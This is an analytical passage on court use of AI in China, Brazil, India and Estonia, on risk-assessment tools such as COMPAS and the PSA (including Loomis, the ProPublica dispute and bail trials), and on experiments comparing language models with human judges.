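In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which set the national rule. AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however far the technology advances. Judges may choose whether to use AI and may stop at any time. Its output may serve only as a reference for the judge's work or for the supervision of trials.

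A judge may decline the software's help, but the rule lets superiors use the same output to examine the judge's draft. Luo also describes compulsory searches and alerts, which are hard to reconcile with the freedom to opt out.

The top court has since repeated the rule largely unchanged. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain in an assisting role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, Caixin reported. Liu Guixiang, another judge on the court, had warned in September 2025 of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*).

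Shenzhen's guide is newer and stricter than the national rule, but it is guidance from one city and its research partners. Its ban on suggested rulings seems to conflict with software used elsewhere in China. The 206 system recommends criminal sentences, and some of the platforms Luo describes propose corrections to a judge's draft. The national rule probably allows both, because a judge can still reject the software's suggestions.

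### Official figures and independent studies

*AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) cites a 2023 report by Chinese officials on court technology, in which over 97% of courts used software that automatically sends judges similar cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. A court might count as using a tool even if only one judge had tried it. The generative AI figure is surprisingly high for 2023 and may include software that fills in templates.

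In 2022 the information center of China's top court said that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third, according to Chen, a reporter for the South China Morning Post. Zheng reports that the average Shenzhen judge handled 744 cases in 2025, up 50% (249 cases) from the year before.

The headline on Zheng's article described this as "50% faster", but judges can handle more cases without handling each one faster. They could have worked longer hours, had more assistants or received simpler cases. Courts across China concluded 8.9% more matters in 2025, so part of the rise was probably unrelated to Shenzhen's software. Shenzhen's average was also 261 cases above that of its province, but without the gap for earlier years, this does not show how much of the lead came from AI.

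The figure also gives a rough idea of how much time judges have to check the output. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year and handles 744 cases has about 2 hours and 40 minutes for each, including reading, hearings and writing. The same schedule would leave about four hours for each of the previous year's 495 cases. Many cases are short or end in a settlement, and assistants do some of the work. Still, the time AI saves on drafting helps oversight only if the court lets the judge spend some of it on checking.

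The independent evidence is more limited. Wu and Lin's 23% saving would let a prosecutor handle about 30% more cases in the same time, a substantial gain, but the comparison behind it may not be like with like. Liu and Li examined the quality of judges' reasoning. They argue that a model that writes reasons for a judge's first impression may strengthen that impression, even when it is wrong. In the fish case, a judge who doubts the restaurant would receive a fluent justification for those doubts. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

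Some of these researchers are also not fully independent of the courts and prosecutors they study. Wu and Lin relied on data from the prosecutors who use the system. Liu later drafted the Shenzhen guide, which SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* calls a flagship result of the institute's cooperation with the court. Working closely with these institutions gives researchers access that outsiders lack, but it may also make them less inclined to publish unwelcome results.

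### Do warnings make judges conform?

In Luo's fieldwork, judges at one court in Jiangsu province called their drafting platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room for their own views. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Wu and Lin found that prosecutors also had a very hard time departing from a recommended sentence once they had seen it.

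These accounts establish that some users feel the pressure, but not how strong it is. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many drafts set off an alert, how often the judge then changed the ruling, and whether the change improved it.

The courts respond that some conformity is desirable. "Same judgment for similar cases" is an official goal, and *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on court technology, argues that warnings can help China approach it because each judge knows only a limited number of cases. If two people commit the same theft in neighboring districts, one should not receive three months and the other two years. An appeal can correct such a difference only if someone files one. Warnings could also expose a judge who has taken a bribe. Zhu reports that authorities investigated and disciplined 995 local court staff in 2025, though she does not say how many cases involved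 corruption.

It is a good argument for asking judges to explain unusual rulings. Judges in other countries also have to explain departures from precedent, but they usually do so in the ruling, where the losing side can read the reasons and challenge them on appeal. In the process Luo describes, the judge explains the departure to superiors before the ruling comes out. The parties do not take part and may never learn that the judge first intended a different result.

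A warning system can also narrow the range of sentences that pass without an alert over time. Suppose sentences for a certain theft have ranged from 4 to 12 months, and the software flags the most extreme tenth of new drafts. If judges move those drafts closer to the usual sentence, the software will compare the next year's drafts with a narrower range of past sentences. An 11-month sentence that previously raised no alert may then raise one, even though the law has not changed. If the law does change, past cases may be a poor guide, as the Thai rulings based on amended statutes showed.

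While a recommended sentence pulls a judge toward the software's number, the Shenzhen system produces a draft that follows the judge's own decision, which may reinforce whatever the judge already thought. Wu and Lin propose that judges form an opinion before consulting AI. This should reduce the pull of the software's number, but Liu and Li worry about exactly that sequence. Also asking the system for the best argument for the other side might help with both problems, but it would take time, which these systems are meant to save. Courts cannot count on training to make judges aware of either effect, since the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* describes training on AI tools in Chinese criminal justice as neither mandatory nor systematic.

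### The influence of private suppliers

Private companies have built many of these tools. iFlytek worked on 206, and the Jamestown Foundation describes an AI assistant for hearings that Alibaba developed and a Hangzhou district court introduced in 2019. Alibaba has its headquarters in Hangzhou, and disputes over its online marketplaces often end up in the city's courts, which creates a potential conflict of interest. Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital".

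According to Sprick, the top court's publishing house manages the court's own language model, Faxin, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University developed it with a company called ModelBest. Investors in ModelBest include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai. Huawei and the two cities could all appear as parties in Chinese courts.

There is no well-documented example of a supplier steering a ruling, and the courts appear to have more control over these systems than the companies do. Luo found that internal court authorities often define what counts as a similar case. Shanghai's tender specifies functions in detail and requires that judges be able to edit the facts the software extracts. Faxin is marketed as having "a correct political orientation", which is a political demand rather than a commercial one.

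Suppliers could still affect outcomes without intending to. If a programmer leaves the victim's forgiveness out of the variables, or gives it too little weight, thousands of recommended sentences may be slightly too long. Wu and Lin report that companies keep the algorithms hidden by claiming trade secrets. A defendant therefore cannot find such a mistake, whether it came from the company or from the court's instructions.

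### Brazil's tools

Brazil has many smaller systems, and a national register of court AI lists 147 of them, according to *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026). The Supreme Court's first, VICTOR, dates from 2018. It sorts appeals by whether they raise an issue of general importance, which the court requires before it will hear them. Burgos cites research that VICTOR reduced this task from 44 minutes of human work to five seconds. The five seconds are the software's running time and don't include any human check. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on the Brazilian Judiciary* (Silva and Souza) also discusses two other systems at the court, Rafa2030 and VitórIA.

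Brazil's Supreme Court launched MARIA, its first generative AI system, in December 2024. The court's technology department built it. MARIA summarizes appeals, extracts information from certain complaints and drafts headnotes, the official summaries that appear with a court's decisions. The newspaper Correio da Manhã (2024) reported at the launch that users could edit the drafts directly.

MARIA had no chat window as of 2025. It processes a document and returns a draft, and users ask the technology staff for improvements. A judge therefore cannot ask it which side should win, whereas Shenzhen's guide relies on software to recognize and block such a question. For headnotes, MARIA summarizes an opinion the judges have already written.

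Burgos tested MARIA's headnotes on 17 constitutional cases. He generated them in October 2025 and compared the unrevised text with the published headnotes that court staff had written, judging both against the opinions themselves. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the opinions as the staff's, with one factual hallucination in the 17 cases, and some were better than the official ones. Their weaknesses were mainly in how they communicated the content.

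The result is encouraging, but with one hallucination in only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to almost 29%. Two of the cases had identical opinions, yet MARIA produced different headnotes for them. It also formulated theses, the general rules that a decision stands for, without being asked to. A thesis that the judges never adopted would be a serious error, because the court would publish it in the headnote, which Brazilian lawyers often cite instead of the full decision.

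Burgos concludes that a person must keep reviewing every headnote. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice already requires such review when AI helps with rulings. With MARIA, staff correct a draft instead of writing one. They can do this well because they know which opinion to check and usually have it at hand.

Caseload is also the main reason for using AI at Brazil's other top court, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, which handles most disputes over federal law. The court lists investment in generative AI among its responses to overload, along with 300 temporary judges and 193 new staff members. A later rise in completed cases would therefore be weak evidence that the software helped.

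### India's translation and research tools

In 2019, India's Supreme Court introduced SUVAS, a tool that translates judgments between English and Indian languages. Translation widens access for the many people who do not read legal English. It happens after the judge has decided, but mistakes can still mislead readers. For example, "leave granted" means the court will hear an appeal, but a translation tool could render it as approval of a holiday. A litigant who needs the translation might not notice the error, though a bilingual lawyer would immediately.

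In 2021 India's Supreme Court presented SUPACE, a research tool that finds relevant facts and law in case files. This is closer to a judge's own work than translation is, because the judge may never see a passage that the tool misses. India's approach is otherwise more like Brazil's than China's. It uses separate tools for separate tasks and has no national system that issues warnings about judges' drafts.

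Judges may still use other AI tools when official ones are available. The trial court in Andhra Pradesh cited four AI-generated judgments in August 2025, years after both launches. In June 2026 the Supreme Court released draft regulations on the adoption and oversight of AI in courts, according to DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026).

### Estonia's robot judge

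Estonia often appears in discussions of court-built AI because of a project that did not exist. In March 2019 *Wired* published an article about a "robot judge" for small claims, and other outlets repeated it. Tangermann, in *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog*, wrote that the justice ministry was "officially designing" such a system and that a human judge could revise its decisions.

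The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the Wired article misleading and said that Estonia's public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge, or even an ambition to start one. The ministry was looking for ways to reduce the courts' workload by automating procedural steps.

Those steps include some procedural decisions, so Estonia's denial does not rule out letting software make some decisions. Most procedural decisions are routine, such as setting a deadline, but rejecting a claim because it arrived late can end a case just as a judgment does. Still, automating procedural decisions is very different from having software weigh evidence and decide who owes money, as in the robot judge story.

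### Court-built systems and public chatbots

There are thousands of documented errors from chatbots and commercial legal tools, but very few from systems that courts built themselves. Part of this difference probably exists because the court systems make fewer errors. MARIA summarizes an opinion it is given, while a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for a helpful precedent may be asking for one that does not exist. Shenzhen's guide requires legal reasoning to draw on a certified library. A court can also leave out features that cause trouble, as Brazil did with the chat window.

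But a good library does not prevent hallucinations, since the commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested also searched legal collections and still hallucinated. Sprick describes a Chinese test, LawBench, in which models predicted criminal sentences well but did much worse when they had to cite or apply specific articles of law. Many of those models are now old, and current ones may do better. Faxin's results are not public.

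Outsiders also have fewer chances to find errors in court-built systems. A Shanghai defense lawyer cannot examine a recommendation from the 206 system, whereas opposing lawyers could read the American filings that contained fake citations. Chinese courts published almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, according to Zhu, compared with 36.2 million matters concluded. Some of those matters were enforcement cases with no judgment to publish, but many rulings remain out of public view. Without a chat window, a judge also has no conversation to paste into a ruling by accident, which is how the AI use in Esquel and Spain came to light.

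The errors may also be harder to recognize than an invented precedent. If the software compares a theft with the wrong earlier cases, the resulting sentence could be four months too long and still look normal, and even the judge who imposed it may not know it is wrong.

The evidence therefore does not yet show that court-built tools fail less. They probably invent fewer sources when they summarize a known text, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they do better at recommendations and warnings. Tests like Burgos's could help provide it. He printed all 17 of MARIA's unedited headnotes in an annex, so anyone can compare them with the opinions and check his scores.

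## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide on bail or a sentence. These scores come from statistical software, not generative AI. The software applies a formula to facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, so it cannot invent a case. Researchers know much more about how judges use these scores than about how they use generative AI, partly because later arrests and missed hearings appear in public records.

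### How a record becomes a score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool made by Northpointe. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, its scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or that staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe does not disclose how its formula weighs the answers. Each score ranges from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

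These scores rank defendants against a comparison group. A score of 8 means roughly that the formula rates the defendant as riskier than 70% of that group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the state's corrections department as warning that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even without any violent offense. Wisconsin judges see the scores as bar charts attached to the presentence report, which describes the defendant's background.

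The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), from the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures, is a tool for bail decisions. It uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, but not race or gender, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge receives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

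The PSA formula is public and simple enough to work out by hand. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes how it is built. For the risk of a new crime, being 22 or younger adds two points, a pending charge adds three, and one missed hearing in the past two years adds one. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one recent missed hearing has six points, which convert to a score of 4. At 23, with the same record, he would have four points and a score of 3.

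The Decision-Making Framework, a further set of rules, converts the scores into a recommendation. Local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose these rules together, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022). The formula estimates the risk, but how much risk a county should tolerate is a policy choice, so the same scores can lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in the next.

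### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

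Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but could not check a secret formula. The state's supreme court replied that he could check the information that went into it. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he could argue that other facts made the scores wrong. The judge had seen only the same report.

Loomis could check the inputs to his COMPAS score but not the formula. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests, he could confirm that his 12 arrests were recorded correctly and still be unable to show that the score was too high. His expert witness testified that a sentencing judge would not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

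Loomis also objected that the scores were based on groups instead of on him, and that the formula took gender into account. The court answered that a judge could weigh the scores alongside individual facts, and that using gender made the predictions more accurate. Data from Florida support the second point. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. High scores overstated the risk for women in the county studied, which was not using Northpointe's separate version for women.

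In July 2016 the Wisconsin justices upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

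- Northpointe has kept secret how the formula weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The comparison group is national, and nobody has yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population.
- The tool was developed for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

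The court applied its own limits leniently. The sentencing judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, which comes close to using it to decide whether to send the defendant to prison. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Nobody else could verify his statement, just as nobody else could verify Judge Padilla's testimony in Colombia that he had decided before he asked ChatGPT. The warnings give no guidance on how much a judge should discount a score. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

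### ProPublica and Northpointe

Seven weeks before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. It had obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. Its main comparison covered 7,214 people. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and it defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years.

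The two sides calculated different percentages from the same people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those rated low, share who reoffended | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe relied on the third row, where a medium or high score was correct about equally often for both groups, so a judge could draw much the same conclusion from it regardless of the defendant's race.

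Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested COMPAS for calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race, and found that it met this standard.

ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing the data. It dropped people it could not follow for two years, unless they had already reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The last two rows of the table are therefore probably too high. The first two hardly change, so the mistake does not explain the gap that ProPublica found.

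### Why both sets of figures can be correct

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these percentages depend on each other. For any group of defendants and any cutoff for "high risk",

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The terms are:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
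- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rated high risk.

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend. A tool with a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 misses 35% of them and correctly flags the other 325. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6, those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 542 people, including 217 who will not reoffend. Those 217 are 43% of the 500 defendants who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 43%.

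In a second group of 1,000 defendants, 400 will reoffend, and the tool has the same PPV and FNR. It flags about 433 people, 260 of them correctly. The other 173 are false alarms, or 29% of the 600 people who will not reoffend. The tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but in the first group it gives a high-risk rating to 43% of the people who will not reoffend.

A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% by flagging fewer of its members. But with the PPV still at 0.6, the tool would then miss about 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Two groups with different base rates and the same PPV cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the tool produces no false positives, which no real tool achieves.

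In Chouldechova's Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with a similar PPV for both groups, some gap in the error rates was unavoidable. The gap ProPublica reported therefore doesn't by itself prove that Northpointe made a bad formula. But the base rates don't fully determine the size of the gap. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did with Black reoffenders, instead of 48%, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%, given the same base rate and PPV. Part of the gap therefore comes from how often COMPAS gave white reoffenders a low score.

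The mathematics also doesn't determine which measure a court should use. A judge has reason to want a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, especially if that means jail. Equalizing the false positive rates would generally require a different cutoff for each race, so two people with the same estimated risk could be treated differently.

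Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her analysis concerns tools whose high scores bring harsher penalties. Wrongly rating someone high-risk does less harm if the score leads to help, such as drug treatment, instead of jail. A court can therefore reduce the harm from unequal error rates by changing how it uses the scores, even if it cannot make the rates equal.

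The base rates are also less certain than they may appear in the equation, because they are based on arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the recorded one. The formula may then look equally reliable for both groups because the same distortion affects both the scores and the arrests used to check them.

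### Scores compared with ordinary people

COMPAS predicts only modestly better than chance. ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 64% of the time, while Northpointe's own study reported 68%. Only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people recruited online in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). Participants read short descriptions of defendants from ProPublica's data, which included age, sex, charge and criminal record but not race. Each participant judged 50 defendants, and the researchers took the majority answer of about 20 people for each defendant. The majority was right 67.0% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

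Although the participants were not told the defendants' race, their errors also differed by race. They wrongly predicted a new crime for 37% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 27% of the white ones. For COMPAS, the figures were 40% and 25%. Dressel and Farid built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it predicted about as well as COMPAS. The other questions in COMPAS seem to add little accuracy, which makes it harder to justify keeping its formula secret.

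But the experiment made the task easier than it is in court, because participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get such quick feedback. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. In three other datasets, however, algorithms beat the participants, and the lead was largest when participants received no feedback. So a good formula probably predicts better than a person working alone, but it can help only if judges accept its advice.

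### Kentucky and Virginia

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Stevenson and Doleac cite, an algorithm that decided whom to jail before trial could have cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. In practice, judges still make the final decision.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial both rose. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after she accounted for different trends across the state.

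The score may also matter less than the recommendation attached to it. Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the risk predictions given to judges did not, and found that the recommendations by themselves affected judges' decisions. The local rules that turn a score into a recommendation can therefore change who goes to jail even if the formula stays the same.

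Virginia began using risk scores for some sentences in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation of an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups had almost identical risk, so a sudden difference in sentences must come mostly from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

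Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders without risk scores as a control group. Low-risk people received shorter sentences and high-risk people longer ones, but total incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, though it should have fallen if the scores had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

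The study's main explanation is that judges had goals besides preventing crime. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores. But judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

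Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges more often showed leniency to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Judges' freedom to depart from the software protected some young people from harsh recommendations, but it also allowed this unequal treatment.

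In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the scores had not detectably improved public safety or reduced incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen overall, but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Whether this would have been an improvement depends on how much a court thinks youth should excuse a crime.

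In 2025, Virginia passed House Bill 1642, which requires a human to make decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole, and preserves a defendant's right to challenge an AI tool's recommendation. Virginia's judges already had the final say during the period Stevenson and Doleac studied, so this requirement alone would not have changed the study's results. The right to challenge a recommendation could matter more, but only if the defendant can find out how the tool produced it.

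### A randomized trial in Dane County

The best evidence on whether scores improve judges' decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the PSA. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the last digit determined whether the judge saw the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that this assignment was essentially random. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defense lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area.

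The judge could release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. The table summarizes Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts of these decisions. For cases in the first column, the researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation but did not show it to the judge.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
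| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but demanded cash bail about as often as before. As in Virginia, the advice seems to have changed who received the harsher decision more than how many people did.

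It is difficult to tell whether these decisions were better, because nobody can observe whether a person given cash bail would have committed a crime after an unconditional release. The trial gets around this because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people in each group would miss court if released on a signature bond. If 12 people released without the PSA miss court, but only 10 released with it do, the judge must have identified two more of the 20 when given the PSA. The researchers can measure this difference without knowing who those two people were or whether the total is really 20.

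Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. They also estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to more mistakes than the judge made about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who did not need it. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

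These results are based on interim data from one county, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the first analysis covered only one judge, although several took part in the 30-month trial. The paper also considers how a trial's design can affect a judge's behavior. For example, a judge who sees the PSA in half of the cases may start to apply its logic in the other half too. The two groups of decisions would then look more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

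The definition of a mistake also favors some goals over others. A judge who releases a young parent with a high score may be making a poor prediction, or may have decided that letting the parent keep a job and home is worth the risk. Judges may also have reasons to distrust the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that make both the scores and the judges who use them seem less legitimate.

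Other judges might also have gained more from the PSA's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges elsewhere who overrode an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have. Requiring all judges to follow the recommendations would probably improve most judges' predictions, but would make the best judges' predictions worse.

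## Experiments on AI as judge and on judges using AI

In Dane County, a language model that made the bail decisions on its own did worse than the judge. A judge might still benefit from using one, because even a model with poor judgment can find a missing document in a long file. But a model that decides well by itself can mislead a judge who stops reading the file. Researchers have therefore run separate experiments on models as judges and on people using models.

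### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The case was a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes prosecution at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model received the same packet as the judges, with the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute.

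The case came in four versions. The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Someone who simply applies the law should rule according to precedent, regardless of how sympathetic the defendant is.

GPT-4o behaved this way, as did law students in the earlier research. The judges did roughly the opposite. The defendant's character noticeably influenced them, and precedent constrained them less.

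Posner and Saran then tried to make the model rule more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and in other prompts told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, suggests that this tendency is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment can't show this because it doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training.

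The sample of human judges is also small. The 31 judges were split across four versions, about eight per version, so one judge's vote changes a version's result by about 12 percentage points.

### A car accident and newer models

Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. Lawtee's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the comparison group this time was 61 federal judges, and that the case involved a driver who injured a friend in an accident while giving him a ride. The judge had to choose which state's law applied to the claim.

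The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to always apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might call for the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version of the experiment, though some other models did. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Newer models have since been released, but the change since GPT-4o was toward even stricter rule-following.

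An "error" in this study is any departure from the formally correct answer. Posner and Saran concede that under a standard, a judge who departs from that answer may be using legitimate discretion. Judges also usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one, so the experiment compared the models with judges who lacked their normal help. Still, the models applied a settled legal test to simple facts very reliably.

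### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. The columnist Jason Willick wrote that the result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

Two people convicted on the same evidence should not get different results because one has a more moving life story. A judge's sympathy can depend on whether the defendant resembles the judge or can pay a lawyer who tells the story well. If a law is too harsh, the legislature can change it for everyone, whereas a sympathetic judge helps only the person in the courtroom.

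Posner and Saran favor the other reading. They argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. They also argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge because it decided like a law student, and most people would not want law students as judges.

The argument based on the students is weaker than it sounds, because two groups can agree on one case and still differ greatly in ability. Experienced judges may depart from precedent because they have learned when rules produce unjust results, or because years of judging have made them less careful about following rules. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since it had no independent measure of which result was just.

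A sitting judge's account suggests that the experiment, which recorded only who won, also missed much of what judging involves. In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". But she would probably announce the decision orally instead of publishing an opinion, or add a footnote explaining that she is bound by a higher court. She might urge that court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may get a ruling they regret, and suggests that they settle.

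In his lecture, Posner suggested that the models behave this way because they learn law from published opinions, which he called the "official story". A judge who feels sorry for a defendant will usually justify the ruling with legal reasons and leave the sympathy out, so a model trained on such opinions would learn how judges say they decide. Students study the same opinions, which may explain why they decide the same way as the models.

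Posner's other objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. His own theory implies that the same is true of human judges, but a human judge can be questioned in public, criticized and disciplined. Posner said he would rather have a person do the tossing in a case close enough for a coin toss, "so we can argue about it". In his view, AI could be adopted first in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform.

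### Consistency in harder cases

The models were consistent about the car accident because the law on it was clear. On disputes difficult enough to divide appeal judges, older models sometimes picked different winners when researchers asked the same question 20 times. Perfect scores on settled law are therefore weak evidence of how models will handle close cases.

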